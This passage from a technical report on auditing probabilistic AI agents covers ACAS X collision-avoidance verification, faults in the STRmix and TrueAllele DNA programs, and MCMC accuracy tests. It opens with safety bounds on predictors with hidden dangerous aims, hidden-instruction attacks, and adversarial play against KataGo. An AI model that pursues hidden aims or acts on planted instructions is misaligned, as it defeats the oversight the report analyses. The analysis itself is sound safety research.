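The bound holds because the dangerous fraction within each band after training is at most $CR$, and the overall probability is an average over the bands. For example, if one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training raised that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

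Almost everything therefore depends on whether $R$ and $C$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor screens a chatbot's messages, and serious harm to 100 users requires it to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

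The Go results show why it would be a poor assumption to treat a trained network's errors as independent. KataGo's blunders in thousands of games came from the same misjudgment about rings, so their joint probability is far higher than the product of their individual probabilities. A single flaw in how a Predictor recognizes manipulation could likewise make it approve thousands of harmful messages, even if it had no hidden aim. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

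The case for a small $C$ rests on *consequence-invariance*, the requirement that training not reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers would bring about. For example, developers may not choose between saved versions by comparing how their predictions turned out after release. The paper argues that training that meets this requirement could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident. But the theorem still assumes the limit on $C$, and the paper doesn't prove that the limit follows from consequence-invariance.

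An auditor would have trouble verifying these conditions. The paper concedes that neither $R$ nor $C$ can be computed directly in practice. It also concedes that finding many dangerous Predictors in a band could refute a claim that $R$ is small, but finding none could not confirm it. Consequence-invariance is also hard to test from a Predictor's answers, so the auditor would have to inspect the training objective, the data and the rule for choosing the final version, which lie outside both the model and the finished engine. Self-fulfilling predictions are easier to audit, because in this design separate code chooses among them using explicit criteria.

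The argument covers only hidden aims in the Predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents built on the Predictor. It therefore doesn't cover the valve controller's error, where a single honest mistake is enough to cause the harm. The theorem also measures danger by the target posterior, so a Predictor that overlooks a hazard can still count as safe if the data don't reveal that hazard.

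Adversarial questions are also outside its scope. Bengio and colleagues still expect the design to offer some protection, because it would treat an instruction hidden in a document only as a record that someone wrote it. The 2025 proposal includes spending extra computing time on suspicious questions, to work through explanations and correct weak spots as they appear. Extra computation helped KataGo, but the undefended program still lost 72% of its games to an attacker that amateurs can beat, even when it searched 10 million positions per move.

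## What have examinations of working explicit-model systems found?

Auditors have also examined explicit probabilistic models in aircraft collision avoidance and forensic DNA analysis, where mistakes can kill people or send them to prison.

### How ACAS X turns a model into advice

Regulators require large commercial aircraft to carry a system that warns pilots of a likely collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a successor called ACAS X. Like the valve controller, it starts from a written model with probabilities and utilities. The model describes how two aircraft are likely to move. It gives a large negative value to a near collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also gives a small negative value to each advisory, because pilots won't accept a system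 that interrupts them too often.

Engineers solve this model long before takeoff. They divide the possible situations into a grid and use *dynamic programming*, which works backward from the end of an encounter. The score of advisory $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the immediate value and $s'$ is the next situation. Suppose a near collision counted as −1,000 and an advisory as −1. If only one advisory were possible, ACAS X would issue it only when it lowered the chance of a near collision by more than 1 in 1,000.

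The scores go into a table. In flight, the software estimates the scores for the current situation from the nearest grid points and, with some extra rules, picks the advisory with the highest score. The table is the stored output of a planner, and ACAS X can give bad advice because of the model, the grid or the estimates between grid points.

### Checking the table against a separate model of flight

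Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, describe an earlier analysis of how probable several undesirable events were in a decision model based on the ACAS X design. That was close to an audit of the model alone. They object that such an analysis inherits the model's assumptions, including errors from dividing continuous motion into steps, and that auditors have to redo it for every new version.

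They instead wrote their own model of flight, in which aircraft move continuously. Both aircraft keep a constant horizontal course and speed, the other aircraft also keeps a constant vertical speed, and the pilot obeys an advisory within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration. For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, a set of situations in which a pilot who follows the advisory can't have a near collision. They proved this with a theorem prover. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates the derivation of such regions, reports that this work took hundreds of hours of human effort.

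Each region has two formulas. One states that the aircraft will be far enough apart at every future moment, which is easy to understand but slow to check. The other splits the situations into cases that a computer can check quickly. Jeannin and colleagues proved that the two formulas are equivalent, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) still uses this pair as a test case.

The proof concerns the regions, not ACAS X itself. To connect the two, the researchers compared the table's advice with the regions at all 648 billion combinations of grid values, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They call this a thorough test rather than a verification because it doesn't cover the estimates between grid points and assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft.

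They counted a grid point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another advisory would have passed. The counts varied with the assumed delay and acceleration of the pilot:

| Safety condition | Points checked | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory is safe even if the system never changes it | About 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| A later advisory can still prevent a near collision | 648 billion | 32 to 899 million |

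These numbers overstate the danger because the conditions are stricter than necessary, and ACAS X sometimes deliberately delays a disruptive advisory when it can still issue one later. But some counterexamples revealed real faults.

In one of them, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass in 20 seconds. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 feet per second. The other is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. If neither changes course, the ACAS X aircraft will be 560 feet above the other when they pass. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at the minimum acceleration gains only about 70 feet, while the other aircraft descends to 100 feet above the ACAS X aircraft's starting height. They pass about 30 feet apart vertically unless ACAS X changes its advice in time. The developers had already found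 this behavior in simulations and were correcting it.

In another case, the table's advisory for a descending pilot is to keep descending. An initial advisory to climb would have prevented a near collision, but by the time the pilot could respond to a second advisory, no advisory would prevent one.

The comparison shows that the advice is bad but not why. Jeannin and colleagues attribute some counterexamples to the small penalty on advisories, which is a utility. They also note that real aircraft at high vertical speeds may level off, whereas their own flight model assumes that aircraft continue straight. An auditor would need the original decision model to distinguish these explanations from an error caused by the grid.

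When the developers release a new table, the safe regions remain valid, but someone has to repeat the 648 billion comparisons. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later extended the proofs to encounters in which both pilots make independent decisions. It still describes direct verification of the implementation as infeasible, with at least half a trillion cases to consider.

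### When neural networks replaced the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the scores, and together the networks took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated.

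*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that can prove statements about such networks. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we knew which units were passing on their input, the network would reduce to a linear formula, but there are $2^{300}$ possible combinations. Reluplex searches for an input that violates a required property and considers the two cases for a unit separately only when it has to. It either finds a violation or shows that none exists, with a small risk that rounding errors in its arithmetic make the result wrong.

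The researchers tested ten properties, each on the networks it applied to:

| Required property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If it is distant and much slower, give "clear of conflict" a score within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
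| If vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| If it is large and the last advisory was "weak left", repeat that or advise "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |
| Four other properties of particular situations | Each proved for one network |

The 35 violations were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. But in the violation after "weak left", the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. An auditor who read only the decision model, or even the whole table, would have missed this disagreement.

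Each of these properties concerns a network's response to a single situation, but a collision results from a series of advisories and the aircraft's movement between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks and the aircraft together. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories and another aircraft that flies in a straight line.

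One examination of the ACAS Xu networks started from every possible near collision and worked backward one second at a time, keeping only the earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. If this process reached a situation with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where ACAS Xu is not yet active, then following the networks' advice could lead from a normal start to a near collision. The examination rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of cases finite, and then replayed each failure without rounding.

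The method usually found real failures in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft with ACAS Xu is already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it when the networks turn it back into danger. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the measured angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

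The researchers also proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, but they suggest that a real system could keep the rounding. It would then behave like a large lookup table again and perform slightly worse.

Random simulation was much less effective. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number that engineers had used to evaluate the original networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, an average batch found 17 failures. With the altitudes converging, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches found none.

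Some of the failures may not have come from the compression. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer operating range or an extra "do not turn" advisory might fix one of them, and the extra advisory would change the decision model too. They didn't run the original table in the same situations, so it is unclear how many of the failures the table also has.

The object under examination changed at each stage, and so did the faults that the examination could miss:

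| Object examined | Standard | Faults it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision model | Probability of undesirable events within the model | False assumptions in the model, errors in the table |
| ACAS X table | Safe regions from a separate flight model | Errors between grid points or from inaccurate sensors |
| Single ACAS Xu networks | Ten required properties | Collisions caused by a series of advisories |
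| ACAS Xu networks with simulated aircraft | No near collisions | Effects of sensor noise, pilot delay and maneuvers by the other aircraft |

These methods depend on the problem being small and the harm being exactly defined. The ACAS X table has seven inputs, so researchers could check every stored entry, and a near collision has an exact definition in feet. Nobody can list all the situations a general agent might meet, and few harms have such clear boundaries. ACAS X also finishes its planning before takeoff, whereas an agent that plans while it acts, such as POMDP Coder, has no finished table to examine. Judging an agent's actions against a separately written model of the danger would work better for general agents, but only where someone can write such a model.

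### How a DNA program weighs the evidence

DNA from a gun or a mask often comes from several people. At each tested location on the genome, a person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. The laboratory instrument displays them as peaks. Alleles from different people can overlap, and when the sample is small, some peaks go missing and stray ones appear.

STRmix and TrueAllele are competing *probabilistic genotyping* programs for interpreting such mixtures. Each has a statistical model, described in publications, that gives the probability of a set of peaks if particular people contributed particular amounts of DNA. A Markov chain sampler, the same kind of engine as in the valve example, moves among possible explanations of the peaks. The program turns the samples into weights for the contributors' possible genotypes (combinations of alleles).

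The result is a *likelihood ratio*. It compares the probability of the peaks if the suspect contributed with their probability if an unrelated person did. In the simplest case, with one unknown contributor and one location,

$$LR = \frac{w_s}{\sum_g w_g f_g},$$

where $w_g$ is the weight of genotype $g$, $f_g$ is its frequency in the population, and $s$ is the suspect's genotype.

Suppose two genotypes could explain the peaks. The suspect's has a weight of 0.8 and a frequency of 0.05, and the other has a weight of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.10. The ratio is 0.8/0.06, or about 13. If the sampler instead returned equal weights, the ratio would be 0.5/0.075, or about 7. The program multiplies the ratios from separate locations, so the same error at 20 locations would make the final answer about a million times too small.

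### What went wrong in STRmix

STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, lists fifteen coding faults that affected the likelihood ratio. Several had nothing to do with genetics:

| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The program multiplied the day, hour, minute and second to start its random number generator, and the hour is zero just after midnight | All runs started between midnight and 1 a.m. used the same starting value |
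| The count of sampling steps could exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest number the software could store | Usually an error message, but occasionally wrong weights |
| Settings could change depending on the timing of parallel tasks and the type of disk in the computer | In the worst case, a different value for a population setting used in the calculation |
| The input file could list the same peak twice | In some circumstances, the program penalized a stray peak twice |

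Nobody could have found these faults by reading the published statistical model. The overflow in the second row is a counterexample to the argument that an engine gets closer to the declared meaning the longer it runs. It occurred only in extremely long runs and typically made the ratio too low, which could wrongly exclude a person who had contributed DNA. The developers had corrected it in one series of versions, but accidentally reintroduced it when they made the code more efficient.

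The best-known fault was discovered in Queensland, Australia, in 2014. According to STRmix (2016), it affected only some mixtures of DNA from three or four people and changed the likelihood ratio by about a factor of ten in either direction. News reports and later court briefs put the number of affected cases at 60, but according to STRmix (2021), not all 60 results changed. The laboratory amended 24 witness statements before the cases came to trial. Some of these gave the same figure as before because Australian laboratories cap the ratio at 100 billion. A review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found 22 further instances, or about one in 900.

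A drop in the ratio from 100 billion to 10 billion hardly matters. But if an engine understated the valve's fault probability after silence by a factor of ten, the controller would run the valve.

### A disagreement about the same sample

Much larger differences can arise without a coding error. In a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Foley*, TrueAllele produced a match statistic of 189 billion for evidence that had produced a statistic of 13 thousand under another method. The American Civil Liberties Union cited this as an example of how programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele can disagree.

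According to STRmix, the lower figure came from an older technique that doesn't need a computer. A third method gave 23 million. TrueAllele's developer attributes the differences to how much of the data each method used. For example, the older technique ignored the heights of the peaks and the victim's known genotype. On that account, the 14-million-fold gap came from the models, and better sampling would not have closed it. When two systems disagree, an auditor therefore has to check whether they were solving the same inference problem before attributing the difference to either engine.

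### Who may read the source code?

In 2017, police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting. Samples from the guns were unsuitable for traditional DNA analysis, so the State sent the data to Cybergenetics, the developer of the TrueAllele software. The program linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code to challenge the software at a hearing on whether the science behind it was generally accepted, but the trial judge denied the request.

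Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, argued that the code was a trade secret and that the defense didn't need it. More than thirty validation studies had tested the program, some on laboratory-made samples from known contributors and others on casework data. Such studies test the model and the engine together. The prosecution added that the forensic community's guidelines call for testing but do not require a code review. Perlin also estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take one person eight and a half years.

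The company offered to let an expert inspect the code, but only under supervision, with handwritten notes and an automatic $1 million fine for a breach.

The defense and its supporters had several replies:

- Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies himself and advised on the other.
- The studies covered relatively few samples, and software can be right on all of them but wrong on a slightly different one.
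- The version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the State cited.
- No study had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology made the last point in a 2016 report. It called for independent evaluation of whether a program's methods are scientifically valid and whether its software implements them correctly. The first question is roughly about the model and the second about the engine.

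In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed the trial judge's decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the source code and development records of novel DNA software, under an order that protects the developer's secrets. The court didn't rule that TrueAllele was unreliable. Eighteen other courts had refused independent review of TrueAllele's code, but the judges gave those decisions little weight because the other courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and the existing studies.

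The court's strongest evidence was the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. It had passed several validation studies, but when a federal judge ordered the release of its code, reviewers found an undocumented function that dropped some locations from the calculation. The program tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt, and the method in the code differed from the one its developers had described in publications and sworn testimony. An auditor who examined only the published model would have approved a calculation that the software didn't perform.

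STRmix was a weaker example because the judges acknowledge that testing had found its errors first, although the introduction to their ruling credits the release of its code with exposing them. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix published a breakdown of the 14 faults known at the time. Users or developers had noticed three during use and found the other 11 by calculating intermediate results separately. Outside experts had inspected the code three times while some of the faults were present and had found no faults that affected performance. This is the developer's own account, but it suggests that reading code is an unreliable way to find rare numerical errors.

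The State then defended the validation studies before the Supreme Court of New Jersey. It asked for further testimony about the source code if the court was not satisfied that the scientific community accepted TrueAllele.

Reading the code also can't show whether the sampler ran long enough on a particular mixture. STRmix's procedure therefore requires an analyst to review diagnostics from every run.

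### The official scientific review

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, spent several years reviewing this field. Its report, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), concludes that probabilistic genotyping is the best available approach to DNA mixtures, but that the public validation data lacked the detail outsiders need to assess how reliable the method is.

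Several laboratories invited the reviewers to inspect their validation studies privately. They declined because the public would then have to trust the reviewers instead of the laboratories. The reviewers also warn against applying a program's average reliability to a particular case. An expert needs results from known samples of similar complexity, but current proficiency tests focus mostly on single-person samples and simple two-person mixtures.

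The review initially aimed to assess how reliable the likelihood ratios were, but Butler and colleagues decided that this wasn't feasible, largely because no sample has a single true ratio. Analysts can reasonably choose different models, assumptions and algorithms.

This makes it hard to judge a program as a whole, but it affects the engine less. Once an analyst has fixed the model, the data and the two hypotheses, the declared meaning determines a single ratio. The separate calculations that exposed most of STRmix's faults relied on there being one correct ratio.

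DNA programs are an imperfect guide to agents because they don't act. They produce a number, and analysts, lawyers and judges have months to question it. The Queensland laboratory could correct its statements before trial. A valve controller acts on its engine's answer immediately, so someone has to find such a fault before deployment or build a check into the controller. DNA laboratories can also prepare mixtures from known people to test their programs. Developers of a general agent can simulate cases with known answers, but those cases come from a model that may be wrong.

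## Can tests show that an inference engine is accurate enough?

Most tests of inference engines rely on simulated cases with known answers. The most common test of an MCMC engine instead runs several chains on the same data from different starting points and checks whether they agree.

### Do several chains agree?

The usual measure of agreement is $\hat R$ ("R-hat"). For long chains it is approximately

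$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{\frac{W + D}{W}},$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $D$ is the variance of the chains' averages. If four chains each have a variance of 1, but two average 0 and two average 2, $\hat R$ is about 1.5. It falls toward 1 as the chains settle on the same distribution.

*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) showed that the traditional $\hat R$ misses some clear failures. In one simulation, one of four chains had only a third of the variance of the others, yet $\hat R$ stayed well under the old limit of 1.1. The paper's improved version uses the ranks of the draws and also compares how widely the chains spread. The paper recommends at least four chains, an $\hat R$ below 1.01 and an effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would carry the same information) above 400.

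They present these figures as first checks, to adapt to each application. For the valve, 400 is far too few, because after silence, 400 independent draws contain no faults 65% of the time. In those cases, the controller runs the valve.

Chains can also agree and all be wrong. Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran four chains on a distribution with two well-separated peaks of equal probability, starting every chain in the same peak. After 20,000 steps each, the chains had missed half of the distribution. But over 30 repetitions, the highest $\hat R$ was 1.0023 and the lowest effective sample size was 4,858, so every repetition passed. More chains don't help if they share the same error, because $\hat R$ responds only to disagreement between them. Different starting points would expose the error in the valve-and-pump example, but again the engineers would need to suspect that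 both explanations exist.

The problem also affects a common way of correcting neural networks and variational engines. Independence Metropolis–Hastings draws every proposal from one fixed distribution, such as a network's output, and uses the model to accept or reject it. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (Brown, 2026) proves that inaccurate runs of this method can pass the $\hat R$ check. Under the paper's conditions, an accurate run takes roughly $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q))$ steps, where $p$ is the posterior and $q$ the proposal distribution. A divergence of 20 would require about 500 million steps. A shorter run may never enter a region to which the network gives too little probability, and its output would not show this.

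### The limits of any convergence test

Matsui Smola proves that no finite list of checks can certify that a chain has converged to its target distribution. Each check compares an average over the chain with the same average under the target. For any such list, some chain passes every check but differs from the target on an average that the list leaves out.

*The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) shows that checking whether a sampler has converged is hard even when the tester can examine its code. The tester knows the chain's rule for moving, its starting state and that it will be close to its limit after $t_{\max}$ steps. The tester has to decide whether the chain is already close after a much smaller number of steps, $t$, or still far away after several times as many. "Close" means a total variation distance clearly below 1/4,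 and "far" means clearly above it.

This problem is SZK-hard, so a fast solution would also solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe cannot all be solved quickly. Deciding whether the chain converges quickly from every starting state is coNP-hard, which is stronger evidence of difficulty. With no guarantee and no limit on how long convergence may take, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as the other two.

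The guarantee means that running the chain for $t_{\max}$ steps is enough, but it is hard to find out whether fewer would be. For most chains in practical use, nobody has a useful value of $t_{\max}$. The hardness results are worst-case, though, so they don't show that ordinary chains are hard to check.

### Simulation-based calibration

Another test checks the engine against answers that the tester already knows. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe the procedure:

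1. Draw the hidden facts from the prior.
2. Simulate data from them.
3. Run the engine on those data and collect, say, 100 posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are lower than the true value. This count is the true value's rank, from 0 to 100.

The tester repeats this hundreds of times. If the engine is exact, the true value and the 100 draws all come from the same posterior, so every rank is equally likely. An overconfident engine produces too many ranks near 0 and 100.

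An engine can pass this test without using the data. In the earlier example of a hidden pressure and a noisy sensor, suppose the engine ignores the sensor and returns draws from the prior. The true pressure also came from the prior, so all ranks are equally likely and the engine passes. The true pressure tends to rank high among the draws when the reading is high and low when the reading is low, but these errors cancel when the test combines ranks across all readings.

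Modrák and colleagues fix this by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, usually the likelihood, which is the probability density of the reading given the pressure. The true pressure produced the reading, so it usually has a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior. In this example it does 70% of the time, so its ranks cluster at the high end. Compared with draws from the exact posterior, it would have the higher likelihood 50% of the time.

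In their experiments, the likelihood needed only a handful of simulations to expose an engine that returned the prior. Exposing an engine that ignored one of three data points took about 20. When the engine ignored one of 20 data points, the discrepancy in the likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations. They prove that some data-dependent quantity will reveal any error, but the one they construct requires the exact posterior. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) still follows the older practice of checking parameters one at a time, and acknowledges that an engine returning the prior would pass.

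Rare errors are also hard to detect. Suppose the valve engine is exact after an alarm but always reports a fault probability of zero after silence. In 1,000 simulations with 100 draws each, every rank should occur about 9.9 times. The faulty engine raises the count for the top rank to about 10.9, which is well within random variation, so the test would almost certainly miss the error that makes the controller run the valve.

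### Putting a number on the error

*Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) describes a way to bound how far an engine's answer is from the exact posterior, which calibration tests don't measure. The method estimates the logarithm of the marginal likelihood twice. A forward run starts from the prior and moves toward the posterior in stages, and its estimate is too low on average. A reverse run starts from an exact posterior draw and moves back to the prior, and its estimate is too high on average. The average gap between the two estimates is at least as large as the symmetric divergence between the exact posterior $p$ and the engine's output distribution $q$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$.

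The crudest version has a single stage, in which the engine draws from the prior and stops. For the valve after an alarm, the averages are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Forward estimate | −2.97 |
| Exact value, $\log 0.0585$ | −2.84 |
| Reverse estimate | −2.55 |

In this case, the gap of 0.42 equals the symmetric divergence between the prior and the posterior, so the method detects an engine that does not use its data.

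The reverse run seems to need an exact draw from the posterior, which the engine can't produce. When the data are simulated, the hidden facts that generated them are such a draw. With real data no such draw is available, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Grosse and colleagues compared the bound with the true divergence on three small grids, using 1,000 stages:

| Distribution | True divergence | Bound |
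|---|---|---|
| Mild random variation | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Strong random variation | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Four peaks separated by a barrier | 1.09 | 1.18 |

The bound is tight enough to distinguish a poor engine from a decent one. But after silence, the valve controller is guaranteed to act correctly only if $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is below about 0.0005, and a bound as loose as the one in the first row could not show that it is.

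They also compared two versions of a model that approximates a table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables. One version kept both smaller tables as hidden variables, while the other removed one by algebra. In Stan, the reduced version needed fewer steps, but each took longer, so the full version converged sooner. In WebPPL, a language that runs in JavaScript, the reduced version was far faster on a smaller problem. An auditor therefore couldn't recommend either version without knowing which engine would run it. The tests also exposed a bug in WebPPL when reverse estimates came out well below forward ones, which the theory makes extremely unlikely.

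The method applies directly only to samplers that work in stages. For real data, Grosse and colleagues suggest simulating similar data and checking that forward runs behave alike on both, but they know of no rigorous way to confirm the similarity.

*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) avoids simulated data by comparing the engine with a slower, trusted one on the same real data. Many sequences of internal random choices can lead an engine to the same answer, so the probability that it gives that answer is hard to compute. AIDE estimates this probability by sampling sequences that could have produced the answer. The resulting estimate of the symmetric divergence between the two engines is, on average, at least as large as the true value.

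In one experiment, an engine missed one of two peaks. Its marginal likelihood estimate suggested that it had nearly converged, but AIDE detected the error. In another, an engine that sampled from the prior got the expected number of clusters in the data about right, and again only AIDE showed that the engine was inaccurate.

AIDE suits an agent's developers, who can use a slow engine in the laboratory to find out how few particles the deployed engine needs. But if both engines miss the same peak, they will agree even though both are wrong. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka doubt that near-exact inference is feasible for most interesting models, and they say AIDE is not yet practical for ordinary MCMC.

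### Checking near the observed data

The ordinary calibration test averages over everything the prior allows, but an agent has to act on one set of readings. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) adapt the test to those readings. They run the engine on the observed data, draw hidden facts from its posterior and simulate further data from those facts. Then they run the engine again on the observed and simulated data together and rank the drawn facts as before.

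They tried the new test on a model like the one of valve quality in different factories, with 50 groups of five measurements. Both ways of writing the model passed 500 rounds of ordinary calibration. When the groups differed widely and the measurements were precise, the version that draws each group's value directly passed the new test, and the version that rescales a standard normal value failed. When the groups were similar and the measurements noisy, the direct version failed. The better way to write the model therefore depends on data that the auditor may not have yet. In this case, Stan's warnings also indicated the problems.

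An engine can also pass the new test when ordinary calibration suggests an error. This happened with a model of hare and lynx populations, where the engine was well calibrated near the historical data.

Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a biased engine would stay consistent as data are added. The valve-and-pump sampler is an exception. If it always starts from "valve faulty", it will almost always identify the valve as the cause of the alarm. The test then simulates an alarm from a faulty valve, and the engine identifies the valve again. The engine passes, although there is a 40% chance that the pump caused the original alarm. Ranking the likelihood doesn't reveal the error, because either fault makes the alarm certain.

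Repeating inference hundreds of times for each reading is also too slow for most agents that use MCMC, though it takes only seconds with a trained network. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes a faster approach for trained networks, in which a second model predicts where the network is badly calibrated. That model is also trained on simulated cases, so it may be no more reliable than the network on a strange reading.

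Local tests can disagree with broader ones. According to *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026), failing a test close to the observed data is evidence of a problem even if a broader check looks satisfactory, although the test can't identify the cause. Different measures can also conflict. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (2026) tested engines on datasets five times as large as any they had trained on. The engines with the best calibration ranks gave joint ranges that contained the true values too rarely, while another engine had better joint ranges but worse ranks.

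### Data that the model did not foresee

Tests on data simulated from the agent's model are informative only if the agent will receive similar data in use. In the pressure example, simulated readings have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so no test of realistic length would include the reading of 100 from a broken sensor. An auditor can feed that reading to the engine and compare the result with a trusted engine's, but only if the auditor thinks to test it.

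Real data can expose some of the model's false assumptions. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, data comparisons and engine checks together flagged 88% of the faulty programs and only 2% of the correct ones. But they caught only 26% of one kind of fault, in which the faulty program often still matched the main features of the data.

An agent's choices also affect which errors matter. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans and its engine greatly overvalues one of them. A test that samples plans at random finds an error rate of 0.1%, but the agent chooses the plan that looks best, so it picks the overvalued one every time. An opponent can exploit the same kind of weakness, as the programs that lured KataGo into forming rings did.

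Developers can partly correct for this by running the whole agent inside its model and testing the engine on the situations that result. Those tests would include unusual situations that the agent seeks out, as long as the model represents them. They would not show what happens when the agent's actions lead to situations the model describes wrongly.

### What a passed test allows an auditor to claim

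| Test passed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| $\hat R$ and effective sample size | On these data, the chains agreed about the quantities checked |
| Simulation-based calibration | On data from the model, the test detected no miscalibration in the quantities checked |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | On the simulated data, the estimated bound on the average divergence was below a stated figure |
| AIDE | On these data, the engine's estimated divergence from a named reference engine was small |
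| Calibration near the observed data | Around these data, the engine's answers were consistent with one another |

Each claim covers only the model, engine version, settings and compute budget that the auditor tested. For tests on simulated data, the auditor should also report the number of simulations. In the valve simulation, a fault without an alarm occurs in one case in 1,000, so an auditor would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

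None of these claims establishes that the engine's error is too small to change an action. To establish that, the auditor also needs to know how large an error would change the action, which is usually unknown in the large models where these tests are most useful.

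## Can exact inference, proofs or certificates take the engine out of the audit?

Tests only sample an engine's behavior, so designers have also looked for guarantees strong enough to let auditors leave the engine out. Designers can write models only in languages where exact inference is fast, or prove that the engine is correct. They can also check each of the engine's answers before the agent acts, without examining the engine itself.

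### Models built for exact inference

A *probabilistic circuit* stores a distribution as a network of sums and products. Each input, or leaf, is the distribution of a single variable. A product node multiplies its inputs, and a sum node takes their weighted average. Written as a circuit, the valve model is

$$P(F,A) = 0.01\,[F=\text{fault}]\;p_1(A) \;+\; 0.99\,[F=\text{no fault}]\;p_0(A).$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The leaf $p_1$ gives an alarm a probability of 0.9, and $p_0$ gives it 0.05.

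To find the overall probability of an alarm, the computer sets both brackets to 1, because the valve could be in either state, and gets 0.009 + 0.0495 = 0.0585. Setting the second bracket to 0 leaves 0.009, the probability of a fault and an alarm together. Dividing 0.009 by 0.0585 gives the exact posterior probability of a fault, 0.154. If the valve had 30 sensors that depended only on whether there was a fault, a full table of probabilities would have more than two billion entries, but the circuit would have 62 leaves and each of these queries would still take a single pass.

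Replacing an unknown variable's leaf with 1 is a shortcut for adding up all its possible values. It works if the circuit has two properties, and small changes to the valve program can break either of them:

| Property | Rule | Valve program that breaks it | Total over both readings by the shortcut | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposability | The inputs of a product node involve different variables | Observes the alarm twice | 1 | 0.904 |
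| Smoothness | The inputs of a sum node involve the same variables | Observes the alarm only if there is a fault | 1 | 1.99 |

Software can check both properties from the structure of the circuit, without running any inference.

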